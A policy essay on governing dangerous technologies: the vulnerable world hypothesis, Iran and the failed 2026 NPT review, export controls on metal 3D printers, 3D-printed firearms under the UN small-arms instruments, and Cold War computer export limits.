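*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) offers a thought experiment that removes scarcity and leaves politics unchanged. Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, for beneficial technologies, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom points out that people did not know in advance that nuclear weapons would need material that is so hard to make. In his "easy nukes" scenario they don't, and anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, some metal and a battery.

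If a nuclear bomb could be made from everyday materials, controlling the supply of ingredients would be hopeless, because banning them would shut down much of ordinary life. Secrecy might buy some time, but other scientists could rediscover the method. Even if almost everyone were horrified at the thought of using the bomb, that would not be enough to prevent its use.

The arithmetic is simple. If each of N actors independently has a probability p of using the weapon, the chance that at least one of them does is

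1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose each government or person with access to a technology has a one-in-a-million chance of using it, independent of the others. The chance that at least one of 190 governments uses it is about 0.02 per cent. With ten million people, that chance is over 99.99 per cent, and the expected number of users is ten. The one-in-a-million figure is invented, but any small fixed chance gives the same contrast if the number of people is large enough.

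In practice p can change, which helps explain why restraint among governments has been possible. Other states can find out what a government fears, offer it protection, threaten its trade or inspect its plants. Its leaders usually expect to be in power next year and have a country to lose. Only a few governments at a time are seriously interested in the bomb, so diplomats can deal with each separately. Nobody can negotiate separately with ten million people, and threatening punishment has little effect on someone willing to die in the attack.

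A single failure of the regime would also do more damage if nuclear weapons were easy to make. Pakistan and North Korea both got the bomb despite the regime, but neither has used it in war. If anyone could make one easily, one determined person could destroy a city, and others could do the same.

Sweden's restraint shows that a government may leave a dangerous capability unused for decades. It offers little reassurance about a weapon that individuals can make, because the difficulty of producing fissile material has largely kept individuals from building nuclear weapons. Even if Kemp is right that most states could now build centrifuges, that is fewer than 200 actors, all of them identifiable.

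Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states have limited power to prevent crimes before they happen, the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people have a very wide range of motives. He concludes that a general ability to stabilise such a world would need much stronger preventive policing and global governance. If nuclear weapons were easy to make, this might mean watching everyone all the time.

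In a reply titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that the world is moving towards anything like easy nukes. People often warn that guns, germs, computer hacking and other technologies are letting small groups do ever more harm, but he has not seen a data series that shows such a trend for any of them. He also worries that governments planning around a very unlikely disaster may build institutions that do harm in all the more likely futures, and that a world government with total surveillance could be a disaster in itself.

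The first reply has some force against anyone who says the danger is already growing. It is weaker against the hypothesis itself, because a single discovery could break any earlier trend, as fission did in 1938. The second reply seems stronger, since the proposed solution is certain to have serious drawbacks and the danger may never appear. There are also intermediate responses. For example, a few powerful states might police a dangerous technology at home and force weaker states to do the same. That would be unfair and unstable, but it would stop short of a world government.

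In an article for Aeon, Bostrom and Matthew van der Merwe say it is an open question whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, but that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The contrast between governments and individuals holds either way, because it depends on how many people can use a particular weapon.

### Iran and the treaty since June 2025

Restraint among governments is also under strain, above all in Iran. According to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026), the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent on 13 June 2025, when its war with Israel began. That stock contained up to about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Iran was therefore well past the point where a lack of enriched uranium would have stopped it. It would still have had to build a working weapon and, if it wanted weapon-grade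 material, enrich the stock a little further.

The United States joined the war and bombed the nuclear plants at Natanz, Isfahan and Fordow. By the end of June the IAEA had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety, and Iran suspended cooperation. Iran and the IAEA signed an agreement in Cairo in September on restarting inspections. A month later, Massoud (2025) reported in *UN nuclear chief says inspectors working in Iran* that inspectors were working at some sites but had not been let into the three bombed plants. A second war began on 28 February 2026 and brought further strikes on nuclear facilities.

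By November 2026 the IAEA could monitor almost none of Iran's nuclear programme. Inspectors had visited the Bushehr power station in September but no other facility, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The agency could not conclude that all of Iran's declared material remained in peaceful use. As Libnanews points out, this is a failure of verification, not evidence that Iran has diverted anything. An enrichment plant at Isfahan is an especially serious gap, because the agency still does not know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025 and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the attacks began first.

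The newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reported in November that Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, says inspectors will not see the damaged sites until the war ends permanently and Iran's conditions are met. As of October, the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, had seen no sign that Iran was repairing or rebuilding them. The bombing may well have set back Iran's ability to enrich more uranium, but it also left the agency unable to say where the existing stock is and gave Iran a new reason to want a deterrent.

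Punishment has also been hard to organise. In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for breaking its safeguards obligations, the first referral in 20 years. Russia and China voted against it and will probably veto any new sanctions, according to Indian Defense News' *UN Nuclear Watchdog Chief Presses Iran For Immediate Access To Nuclear Sites* (2026). Pressure on a government works best when the major powers apply it together, and they no longer do so with Iran.

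The same dispute contributed to the failure of the NPT review conference in New York in April and May 2026. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, produced four drafts of a final document, each weaker than the last in important places. Early drafts discussed Iran's violations and the attacks on its facilities at length. The final draft had one paragraph, which included the statement that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". It was still in brackets because states had not agreed on it. The drafters had also dropped mention of North Korea's nuclear programme and a call for a successor to New START (Geo News, *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations*, 2026). On 22 May Viet decided not to put the document to the conference.

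The United States blamed Iran. Viet told reporters that "no one blocked consensus", but called the line about Iran a very important reason for the failure, according to NDTV's *UN nuclear treaty review ended without consensus due to US-Iran disputes*. An attempt to save the less controversial part, on improving the review process, also failed because Russia, China and Iran blocked it, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

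Opinions differ on how much failed NPT review conferences matter. Viet called a third failure in a row "disastrous for this regime", according to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) attributes the failure more to the format, since the conferences of 2015 and 2022 had also deadlocked over a single regional issue. Repeated failures would hardly matter if scarce materials alone kept states from getting the bomb, but they could do real harm, perhaps only after years, if restraint depends partly on each government's confidence that its neighbours will stay restrained too. No additional state is known to have acquired the bomb since North Korea's first test in 2006.

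## 3D printing and the export controls on nuclear equipment

If many states could build centrifuges without help, as Kemp argues, export controls mostly slow a weapons programme and make it easier to notice. Metal 3D printing worries some analysts because it might weaken both effects. A government that printed its own components would not have to order them from foreign suppliers, who could refuse or report the request.

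### How a control list works

The main lists of nuclear equipment come from the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose member countries export nuclear technology. Its "trigger list" covers items made specifically for nuclear use, and a second list covers dual-use goods. Members write both lists into national law. The UK's export control list, for example, marks entries taken from them with a T or an N.

Export control lists usually define products by measurable properties, such as the accuracy of a machine tool or the purity of a metal, so that exporters can tell which products are covered. When an exporter applies for a licence, officials look at who the buyer is and what the product is for. Members of an export control regime tell each other about the licences they refuse, which makes it harder for a rejected buyer to get the product from another member country.

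An order for parts can be a sign of a nuclear weapons programme. Brockmann and Kelley (2018), in *The Challenge of Emerging Technologies to Non-Proliferation Efforts*, recall that Pakistan once approached European suppliers to buy metal parts that were unmistakably for the core of a nuclear weapon. Orders for dual-use goods are harder to interpret. Montgomery notes that an apparent North Korean order for certain metal tubes was a good sign of centrifuge work, while an Iraqi order for tubes turned out to be for rocket motors.

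Governments can also control unlisted products through "catch-all" rules, which require a licence if the exporter or the authorities know that a product may end up in a nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programme. Intangible transfers also need a licence if they carry the specific information needed to develop, produce or use a listed item, so an engineer may need one to email a file abroad or teach a course by video call.

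### What a metal printer could change

Many control-list entries cover a production machine only if it is "specially designed" to make a listed item. The missile regime interprets this to exclude any machine that can also make other kinds of component. That leaves out most printers, since their main attraction is that one machine can make many different things. Brockmann and Kelley note that it is hard to tell a printer for missile parts from one for aircraft engines or artificial joints. A buyer might therefore use an unlisted printer in place of several listed tools.

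The second change is that a file can replace a shipment. In *Internet of Nuclear Things*, Hoffman and Volpe (2018) describe a buyer who no longer needs to move components through closely watched ports, because a single build file can contain the design, the printer commands and the specifications of the finished part. If Khan's network had sent Libya files to print instead of centrifuge parts, there would have been no parts to seize on the BBC China.

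Printing may also reduce the need for a machinist's skill. Build files and automated tools capture some of the tacit knowledge that making a part would otherwise require, according to the Stanley Center's *Additive Manufacturing and Nuclear Nonproliferation*, which summarises an April 2018 workshop of officials, engineers and researchers in Berlin. If a file contained enough of that knowledge, the recipient could make a part without first learning how, and would avoid one of the problems that slowed Pakistan's work with stolen centrifuge plans.

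### Would a printer help anyone build a bomb?

The best-known warning came from Volpe and Kroenig (2015) in *3-D Printing the Bomb?*. Kroenig had already found that states with outside help were much more likely to get nuclear weapons, and printing looked like a way to get similar help without a visible supplier. The article compares building a bomb to a jigsaw puzzle in which collecting the pieces is one of the hardest tasks. It argues that a country with a printer and the right files could make many of the specialised pieces quickly, cheaply and with little skill, possibly before anyone noticed. Volpe and Kroenig accepted that this had not happened yet, but they wanted the United States to lead an effort to update the control regimes before it did.

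Robert Kelley, a nuclear engineer, disagreed. He had managed plutonium research and a centrifuge programme at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory, and later became a director at the IAEA. His paper *Is Three-Dimensional (3D) Printing a Nuclear Proliferation Tool?* (2017) argues that in most cases printing gives a would-be bomb-maker no advantage. A printer only shapes material that its owner already has, so it does not relieve the shortage of fissile material.

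Printed parts also have different properties from parts made in the usual ways. In theory someone could print and assemble a complete metal model of a centrifuge, but it would break apart under the stresses that a real centrifuge undergoes. In the 1990s Los Alamos, another American weapons laboratory, printed a coloured plastic model of a whole warhead to show to decision-makers.

Kelley also distinguishes between states and terrorists. A state that wants nuclear weapons usually has factories that can make the parts by older methods. A terrorist group that wanted one crude device would make its task harder by developing a new manufacturing process first. Kelley allows a few exceptions, mainly work with explosives, which printing might eventually make safer. Exporters should therefore watch for customers who ask for unusual safety features.

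Kelley's longer study with Brockmann, for SIPRI, reaches much the same conclusion, but it isn't independent confirmation because the two studies share an author. Brockmann and Kelley point out that a modern centrifuge is simpler to make than a car engine, and that conventional methods make the most demanding parts better. Printing would mostly help with minor supporting equipment. When they wrote, printed parts that had to be very precise also needed finishing on a machine tool that was itself subject to export controls.

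Brockmann and Kelley propose that governments consider new controls if printing allows something that was previously impossible or extremely difficult, or if it gets round an important barrier. They see little reason for governments to act if printing only makes a part more cheaply than some other uncontrolled method.

The test seems reasonable, and its second half allows for the strongest part of Volpe and Kroenig's argument. A printed part may be useful, even if it is worse than a conventional one, to a government that could not buy the conventional one without attracting attention. Brockmann and Kelley accept that using an uncontrolled powder to make a part that would otherwise need a licence is a substantial advantage. The disagreement is therefore mostly about two factual questions: whether the printed part would work, and whether buying the printer, powder and expertise would be less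 conspicuous than buying the part.

The warning looks weakest on expertise. Volpe and Kroenig wrote that digital production takes most of the skill out of manufacturing. Participants at the Stanley Center's workshop thought the skill would move into designing parts, producing powders and running the printers. One said that developing a new printed metal part can take several years.

A design file from another programme is less useful than it might appear, because it is specific to that programme's materials, machines and requirements. Adapting it takes knowledge that usually isn't in the file. The workshop concluded that the nuclear risks were low and mostly theoretical. It considered missiles more urgent because rocket makers were already adopting the technology.

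### What had happened by 2025

A decade after the first warnings, the predicted wave of printed weapons programmes had not appeared. The PRIF report *Additive Manufacturing in the Military Technology Sector* (Suckau, 2025) finds that the worst-case scenarios, including printed weapons of mass destruction, did not come true as printers improved and spread.

For governments, at least, making printed parts that reliably work is a harder problem than buying the printer. Most professional machines cost between €20,000 and €100,000, although large industrial ones cost more. Printed metal usually needs further treatment, its behaviour is less well understood than that of cast metal, and thorough testing often destroys the part. Approving a critical aircraft component takes about five years. The people running a secret weapons programme could skip formal approval, but they would still need to know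 whether their parts would fail.

Armed forces have found printing more useful for repairs. In Ukraine, for example, mobile factories the size of a shipping container print spare parts for weapons. Suckau expects printing to remain an additional option for specialised manufacturing, not to replace conventional production.

Montgomery reports no evidence that 3D printing has made states or other groups more likely to get weapons of mass destruction. The study cited for this dates from 2017, so it provides little evidence about later years. The lack of known cases is also only moderately reassuring, because the concern is that such cases would go unnoticed.

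Montgomery's better argument is that printing would hide only part of a programme. Printed centrifuges give off as much heat as ordinary ones, and heat probably helped reveal a secret North Korean enrichment site at Kangson. A country that can't make its own specialised powders also has to order them, which gives intelligence agencies a new kind of purchase to watch for. Build files are easy to send, but an intercepted one is good evidence of what the recipient wants to make.

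### Whether digital production hides a programme or exposes it

Volpe later took a more balanced view in *Dual-use Distinguishability* (2019), which examines how new technology affects a government's ability to show that its nuclear programme is peaceful. If civilian nuclear companies and weapons programmes use the same printers, rivals may find it harder to tell them apart and may start to arm themselves as a precaution. But digital machines also record what they do, and a government could use those records to prove that its programme is peaceful.

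Hoffman and Volpe note that manufacturers already build sensors into industrial printers and collect data from them remotely for business reasons. They suggest that a network of such machines across the civilian nuclear industry could let suppliers keep track of sensitive files, equipment and materials. Over time, the data would also show what ordinary production looks like, so an illicit order would stand out. Participants at the Stanley Center's workshop discussed a simpler safeguard, a switch that uses satellite positioning to disable a printer if someone moves it to the wrong place.

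These ideas would probably work best with governments that want to reassure others. A government with a secret programme could try to disconnect the machine, or buy one without the sensors. Suppliers may also be reluctant to share customers' data, and Hoffman and Volpe acknowledge that the interests of companies and governments could conflict. Connecting the machines also creates a risk, as hackers could steal design files or alter them to cause defects, Suckau notes.

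Montgomery suggests that AI could likewise help both sides, by speeding up the development of centrifuge components and by helping analysts find where someone is making them. Software can search large collections of satellite images for anomalies, which a person then checks. Early results were mixed. In 2021 work that Montgomery cites, Pike and colleagues at the Savannah River National Laboratory used machine learning to look for weapons-related activity in news articles, and the system missed known cases. AI has improved so much since then that this is weak evidence about what analysts could do now.

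If the main obstacle to printing a sensitive part is knowing how to adapt a design and work out why it fails, an AI model that could give good engineering advice would reduce that obstacle. It would not supply fissile material, and the finished plant would still give off heat. Montgomery expects such technologies to have a small overall effect, because governments have repeatedly tightened controls after discovering a new route to the bomb. That may be right, but the pattern depends on governments agreeing on new controls, which they have found difficult with printers.

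### How Russia's veto moved the controls outside Wassenaar

The control regimes first discussed 3D printing in 2010, and most early proposals failed. In 2014 Australia proposed that the missile regime control metal printers with certain technical features. Those features soon became standard on commercial machines, so the rule would have required licences for a large amount of ordinary trade. In 2016 France proposed that the Nuclear Suppliers Group control printers according to the size of their printing chamber, but other members thought this criterion would also go out of date.

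In 2017, members of the Wassenaar Arrangement relaxed an export-control entry on lasers and accidentally removed controls on some of the lasers used in metal 3D printers. Even when members agree, a proposal to the Nuclear Suppliers Group can take several years to become national law.

Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement have agreed on some narrower controls. In 2016 they added one specialised type of printer for jet-engine parts to the control list, mainly because the list already covered other machines that did the same job. They have also agreed to control the technology for producing certain metal powders for high-performance printing.

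The United States went further on its own. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024), a rule of 6 September, requires a licence to export certain advanced metal printers to any country, along with their specially designed components and related software and technology. Officials will normally approve exports to a group of countries that includes many EU members, Japan, South Korea and Australia, and refuse them to a group that includes China and Russia, according to the trade article *US Department of Commerce Issues New Export Controls on Metal Additive Manufacturing* (2024). They will review applications for other countries case by case.

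The rule also applies inside the United States, where a company may need a licence before it shares the controlled software or technology with a newly hired Chinese or Russian citizen. Exporters do not need an individual licence for countries that have adopted equivalent controls, which gives other governments a reason to copy the rule. The bureau's stated reason for adding printers was to protect an advantage in military aircraft, missiles and propulsion, though the rule could also slow a nuclear programme.

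The bureau said it was acting with several international partners and that the relevant regime had not yet adopted the controls. The main obstacle is that regime's procedure. Wassenaar has 42 members, including Russia, and takes every decision by consensus, according to The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025). Russia can therefore block controls that other members want, including many they would use against Russia. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, which reviews events in 2025, reports that Russia's veto of several additions led a growing number of states and the EU to adopt the blocked controls themselves.

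On 8 September 2025, the European Commission expanded its list of more than 1,800 dual-use items to cover additive manufacturing machines (which include metal printers) and related materials. WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025) explains why a common list matters. More than half of the EU's members had extra national controls, and the Commission warned of an "incoherent patchwork". An exporter could take a product that needed a licence in one member state to another that didn't require one, and ship it out of the EU from there.

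Acting outside Wassenaar avoids the veto, but the resulting controls bind only the governments that choose to adopt them. The most important gap is China, which is not a member of Wassenaar. A diplomatic source told The Star (*Wassenaar Arrangement*, 2026) that China had never applied to join, and admission would require every member's consent. As China's technology advances, a list that does not bind it becomes less useful.

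When Brockmann and Kelley wrote in 2018, only a few states made high-end metal printers, so a small group of governments could have restricted exports of much of the supply. How long that remains true depends largely on China, whose armed forces were already printing metal parts for fighter aircraft by 2015.

### Machines, powders or files

Controls on the best metal printers are probably the most useful of the three options, because the machines are physical objects, expensive, and made by relatively few companies. But a new rule does nothing about machines already abroad, and any technical threshold needs regular revision. The controls can also miss companies that print parts to order. Participants in the Stanley Center's workshop thought that such a company might make and deliver a controlled part without realising what it was, so the buyer would not need a printer.

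Powders are a good second target for export controls if the controls cover only narrowly specified powders. The more exact a powder's composition and purity, the easier it is to infer what someone wants to make with it. A programme also has to reorder powder as it runs out, which gives officials repeated chances to notice. Broad controls would cause much more disruption, because dentists, aircraft makers and weapons programmes can all use the same metals. Even narrow controls would miss a state that can make its own powder, or one that accepts a worse part made from ordinary powder.

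3D-printing files are the hardest to control, although the law already covers many of them. Some governments treat any build file for a controlled item as controlled, while others distinguish files that contain only the item's shape from files that also explain how to give it the necessary properties.

Enforcement is a bigger problem, since officials can rarely detect or prove an illegal transfer. They can audit companies' records, but this takes a lot of staff. Once someone has published a file, as activists did with designs for a plastic gun, removing every copy is virtually impossible.

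Export controls on design files can still influence a company that keeps records and has a business to lose, as the penalty against 3D Systems suggests, but they would do little to stop a government that already has the printers and can get the file from someone willing to break the law.

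## 3D-printed firearms and the UN agreements on small arms

Firearms are a much clearer case than nuclear equipment of production without a choke point, because the maker depends on no supplier that a government could easily single out. An ordinary desktop printer can make many of a gun's parts in plastic from a free design file. A gun can be crude and still kill, whereas a centrifuge part has to withstand enormous stress for a long time.

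The international agreements on small arms depend on knowing who made each gun, and have never depended on guns being scarce. Regional reports to the UN put the number of weapons in Africa alone at more than 60 million, mostly in civilian hands.

### License, mark, record, trace

The United Nations' *Programme of Action to Prevent, Combat and Eradicate the Illicit Trade* (2001) sets out the basic approach. The UN's *International Instrument to Enable States to Identify and Trace* (2005), usually called the International Tracing Instrument, adds technical detail. Both cover small arms, such as pistols and rifles, and light weapons, such as heavy machine guns, which usually need a crew of two or three.

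The UN agreements on small arms leave every state the right to make, import and hold these weapons for its own defence, whereas the NPT allows only some states to have nuclear weapons. They are aimed at the illicit trade, meaning arms made or sold without a government's permission.

The system starts with licensing. Governments promise to control production on their territory and to make unauthorised manufacture a crime. Licensed manufacturers then mark each weapon with their name, the country and a serial number, or with an equivalent code. The mark must be durable and easy to see, and it should be on a part whose destruction would permanently disable the weapon, such as the frame. States keep manufacturing records for at least 30 years and other records, including those of imports and exports, for at least 20.

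Suppose police in one country seize a pistol. They use its mark to identify the manufacturer's country, then send that country's government the serial number, the type and calibre, and an explanation of why the pistol is illicit. The government looks up the sale and finds, say, an export to a dealer in a third country. The police ask that country next, and continue until the records of legal transfers end, which is roughly where somebody diverted the pistol to the black market.

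The two UN agreements on small arms are not legally binding and rely on political commitment and voluntary compliance, according to *International instruments with global outreach*, a teaching module from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime. A state can refuse a tracing request on national security grounds if it gives its reasons. The Firearms Protocol of 2001 is a binding treaty and had 117 parties in March 2019. But its rules on investigating and prosecuting offences apply to crimes that cross borders and involve an organised criminal group, which would probably exclude someone who prints one gun alone at home.

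The system works unevenly even for factory-made guns. According to figures the United Nations (2026) presented in June, 47 per cent of traces found a match in 2025, up from 42 per cent the year before, but the rate was as low as 6 per cent in some categories. Only 22 countries supplied tracing data. The number of states that submitted national reports fell from 120 in 2018 to 83 in 2026. Part of the problem is faulty requests. According to an expert estimate in a primer by Nicolin, Domit and colleagues, in *Technological Developments in Small Arms*, 20 to 40 per cent of international tracing requests describe the weapon incompletely or incorrectly.

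### What home printing breaks

Nicolin and colleagues point out that in 2001 governments assumed a state would license an industrial company to make complete weapons. Someone who prints a gun at home does not apply for a licence. Licensing the sale of printers instead would mostly affect people with no interest in guns, because the same machines make toys, tools and spare parts.

Marking also fails, because a person making an illegal weapon has no reason to give it a genuine serial number. Some makers copy the markings of a commercial model, which can send investigators to a company that never made the gun. The negotiators of the Tracing Instrument had metal weapons in mind, and marks on plastic are easier to remove and harder to recover. Arms companies address this by embedding a marked metal plate in a plastic frame, but that works only if the manufacturer cooperates.

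A 3D-printed gun made without a licensed manufacturer has no production record. Iraq exploited a similar gap in nuclear safeguards before 1991, but nuclear inspectors can now search a suspect building for uranium particles. Printing a gun in plastic leaves no trace as distinctive.

Under the Tracing Instrument, tracing means following a weapon from its manufacture or import to the point where it became illicit. A gun that someone prints without authorisation is illicit as soon as it exists, so it has no legal history to follow and the police have no records to look up. The instrument's definition of illicit weapons already covers unlicensed and unmarked guns, so the problem is not a loophole in the definition.

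They may still have other leads, because many printed guns are hybrids that combine printed and conventional parts. INTERPOL, the international police organisation, told a UN meeting that the best lead on a hybrid may be its barrel, slide or firing mechanism (United Nations, 2026). INTERPOL's database of illicit firearms can now trace individual components as well as whole guns.

That help may not last. *Mitigating the proliferation of 3D-printed small arms and light weapons* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes a strong shift towards designs that need no government-regulated parts. Ammunition may be the closest thing left to a choke point. In a United Nations (2026) transcript, Rueben Dass, a security researcher in Singapore, says that enthusiasts are experimenting with printed ammunition but that its range and lethality are still limited. However, the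 Tracing Instrument covers only weapons, so it does not apply to ammunition.

### How common printed guns are

UNIDIR still places printed weapons "on the periphery of the illicit arms spectrum" and links them mainly to organised crime, drugs and trafficking. It counts at least 52 incidents of extremist engagement with them worldwide between January 2017 and August 2025, or about one every two months. Not all of these were attacks, because "engagement" includes arrests for trying to make or use a printed gun. The count covers only documented cases, so it leaves out anyone the authorities never noticed.

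Dass gave the same figure and said most of the cases involved the far right. He also reported at least 21 cases of young people linked to terrorism and at least eight in which children under 15 tried to make, traffic or use printed firearms.

American figures are much larger, but they include guns that people assemble from kits of nearly finished parts, and they do not count printed guns separately. The US Justice Department reports that law enforcement recovered 92,702 suspected privately made firearms between 2017 and 2023, with the annual number rising from 1,629 to 27,490. These guns have no serial numbers and are often called "ghost guns". The ATF, the US firearms agency, says it is difficult to know how many exist because they have no identifying marks and their makers do not have to keep records.

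Everytown, a group that campaigns for stricter gun laws, counted printed guns separately in 20 US cities with five years of data. WUFT (2025) reports that those cities recovered 32 printed guns at crime scenes in 2020 and 325 in 2024. The number rose tenfold, but the 2024 total averages only about 16 guns per city and is a small share of all the guns recovered. Some of the rise may come from police getting better at recognising printed guns.

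Printed guns may be marginal partly because most criminals can get a factory-made one more easily. There must be other reasons, since North America has the most recorded cases even though the United States is one of the easiest places to buy an ordinary gun. The figures suggest that printing has so far added a small but fast-growing problem to a much larger one.

### The expert group's first meeting

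In 2015 a UN meeting of government experts accepted that 3D printers could produce working firearms, but the chair wrote in a summary that the printers were too expensive for ordinary individuals. In June 2026 a senior UN disarmament official reminded delegates of that assessment and said that the Programme of Action had moved more slowly than the technology.

The occasion was the first meeting of a technical expert group that governments had set up in 2024 to recommend how the two agreements should adapt. The group met in New York on 4 and 5 June and discussed nine guiding questions, according to UNODA's *Open-Ended Technical Expert Group (OETEG)*. The agenda covered printed guns, plastic frames, modular guns with interchangeable parts, and new technology for tracking weapons.

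The group adopted no recommendations, and nobody had expected any at this stage. According to the United Nations (2026) transcript of the closing session, its chair, Michael Imran Kanu of Sierra Leone, wrote a summary and made clear that it did not represent a consensus. According to the summary, the Tracing Instrument has no formal definition of a printed weapon. The summary also lists measures that states had taken or discussed, including criminal penalties for sharing design files, software that blocks gun printing, and better police training. Some states did not want work on printing to take resources away from stopping the diversion of conventional weapons, which seems reasonable given the numbers.

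Delegations disagreed about how strictly to regulate printed weapons. Saudi Arabia opposed any regulatory obligations beyond the existing agreements. Iraq wanted the recommendations to state that all UN members prohibit printed weapons.

The group next meets in 2028 and must agree its recommendations by consensus no later than the 2030 review conference. It had no dedicated funding for meetings in between. Consensus may be hard to reach. On the afternoon that Kanu presented the summary, the wider meeting on small arms could not agree on its final document after objections from the United States and Iran, so it adopted the text by 128 votes to 1, with one abstention. The disputed passages were mostly about other subjects, such as gender and technology transfer, but similar disputes could hold up recommendations on printing. Any recommendations the group does agree on will probably be voluntary,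 like the agreements they supplement.

### Laws against design files

Some national governments have acted sooner, often by criminalising digital blueprints for printed weapons, as Australia, Canada, Jamaica, North Macedonia and Singapore have done. The British government has proposed a similar law. In Jamaica, possessing a blueprint for a prohibited weapon can bring life imprisonment, with at least ten years before parole. Jamaica is also drafting rules on the import and use of 3D printers, which it originally saw no need to regulate.

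In February 2026 the European Commission proposed common criminal penalties across the EU. Each member country would have to set a maximum sentence of at least two years for illicitly creating, acquiring, possessing or sharing firearm blueprints, and at least eight years for trafficking or manufacturing firearms.

Such laws let police intervene before anyone has built a weapon, whereas many older laws apply only afterwards. They also give websites a reason to remove files. Nicolin and colleagues suggest that the transfer of know-how is a promising target, because it is hard to restrict printers without disrupting lawful business. They also note that most of the exchange takes place on open, mainstream websites, which should make it easier for police to follow.

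A law against possessing a firearm design file does not make the file hard to find, because a website in one country can supply readers everywhere. A ban therefore works mainly on people who fear prosecution at home.

### Making the printer check the design

New York enacted a law regulating 3D printers themselves in May 2026, and California followed in September with Assembly Bill 2047. The duty in California's law depends on a future technical standard from ASTM International, a private standards organisation. Until that standard exists, it is hard to tell what the California law will require in practice.

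The general idea is to screen designs before printing. Software slices the digital model into layers and converts it into instructions for the printer. A screening program would examine the model or the instructions and block the job if the object appeared to be part of a gun.

The simplest screen compares each file with a list of known gun files. It rarely blocks an innocent file, but it cannot recognise a new design. A more ambitious version measures how closely an object's shape resembles known gun parts and blocks anything above a chosen level of similarity. A stricter screen catches more gun parts but also stops more honest users, which is the same trade-off as in setting the alarm threshold in nuclear accounting.

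Critics expect screening programs to produce many false positives because gun parts are largely tubes, levers and housings, and many harmless objects have similar shapes. The problem is worse because gun parts are a tiny share of print jobs. Suppose 10 of every million jobs are gun parts, and a program catches 90 per cent of them while wrongly blocking 0.1 per cent of other jobs. For every million jobs, it would stop nine gun parts and about 1,000 harmless objects, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be genuine. These numbers are invented, but any test for something so rare has the same problem.

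The other objection is that someone prepared to build an illegal gun will probably also try to evade the screening, and the online communities that develop the designs already give each other technical support. UNIDIR lists both problems and adds that the software would need constant updates to cover new designs and would depend on federal legislation to make companies comply.

UNIDIR leaves open whether AI could help with the problems of updates and evasion. An AI model might well recognise a gun part it had never seen before, but it would still struggle with a part that has the same shape as a harmless object, because the file may not show which of the two the user intends to make.

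Screening might still stop some people. A curious 14-year-old is much more likely than an organised gang to give up after a blocked print job, and the recorded cases include children. Whether that makes screening worthwhile depends heavily on the false-alarm rate, which is one reason the details of the ASTM standard matter.

### Why banknotes are easier to recognise

Copiers and image software already do something similar for banknotes. Many colour copiers will not copy them, and in 2004 Adobe acknowledged that Photoshop contained a detector supplied by a group of central banks. These systems search for a few marks that central banks deliberately put on their notes, such as a pattern of small rings that appears on many currencies, so they do not need to recognise money in general. Other pictures very rarely contain such a pattern, so false alarms are uncommon.

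Central banks want machines to recognise their notes, and there are few enough banks to coordinate. Gun designers are scattered and often anonymous, and they have no wish to make their designs easy to detect. A forged banknote also has to look like a real one to be useful, whereas a gun can fire without looking like any particular model.

Having the printer add the mark would be a closer equivalent. Many colour laser printers already print faint yellow dots that identify the machine. One project, which UNIDIR considers promising, aims to embed a unique fingerprint in 3D-printed objects that resists tampering and breakage. If this worked on ordinary printers, police could again read something like a serial number from a seized gun, but it would identify the printer, so they would also need a record of who owned that printer. Governments might have to register buyers of household 3D printers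 to restore the records that the Tracing Instrument relies on.

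## Controlling computers by performance limits, from the Cold War to AI chips

During the Cold War, Western governments did something close to registering the buyers of computers. In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to stop Western goods and technology from strengthening the Soviet bloc's armed forces. Until the mid-1980s an American company needed explicit government approval to sell almost any computer to a communist country.

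Controlling computers by performance limits worked well for a long time. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study funded by the US Commerce Department, found few cases in which a hostile country secretly obtained and used a powerful Western computer during the Cold War. But by the late 1980s manufacturers around the world were selling personal computers by the million, and no licensing office could track them all.

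CoCom disbanded in 1994, and the Wassenaar Arrangement took over much of its work in 1996. CoCom's members could veto each other's sales of controlled goods, which Wassenaar's members cannot do. By the mid-1990s, the controls covered only computers above a performance limit, which the United States expressed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Exporters calculated a computer's MTOPS from its hardware design, without running the machine.

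### What makes a computer controllable

Goodman and colleagues argued that a limit makes sense only if an important military problem requires a powerful computer, a hostile country has the people to use one for that purpose, and the computer has features that let governments control it.

They derived a range for the limit from these conditions. The lower end is the most powerful computer whose spread governments cannot realistically prevent. The upper end is the computing power that the least demanding military applications above that level need. A limit below the range is unenforceable, and a limit above it lets the machines that the policy is meant to stop spread. If the uncontrollable machines become good enough for every important application, the range disappears and the policy is no longer justified.

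The lower end depends on what the study calls controllability, which covers a computer's size, the number made, the number of manufacturers and dealers, and how soon a new model replaces it. A small machine sold in large numbers through many dealers can easily change hands without its manufacturer finding out, which is much less likely with a room-sized machine built to order. The study also considers scalability, meaning how easily an owner can add processors, because a buyer could import a modest computer legally and upgrade it afterwards.

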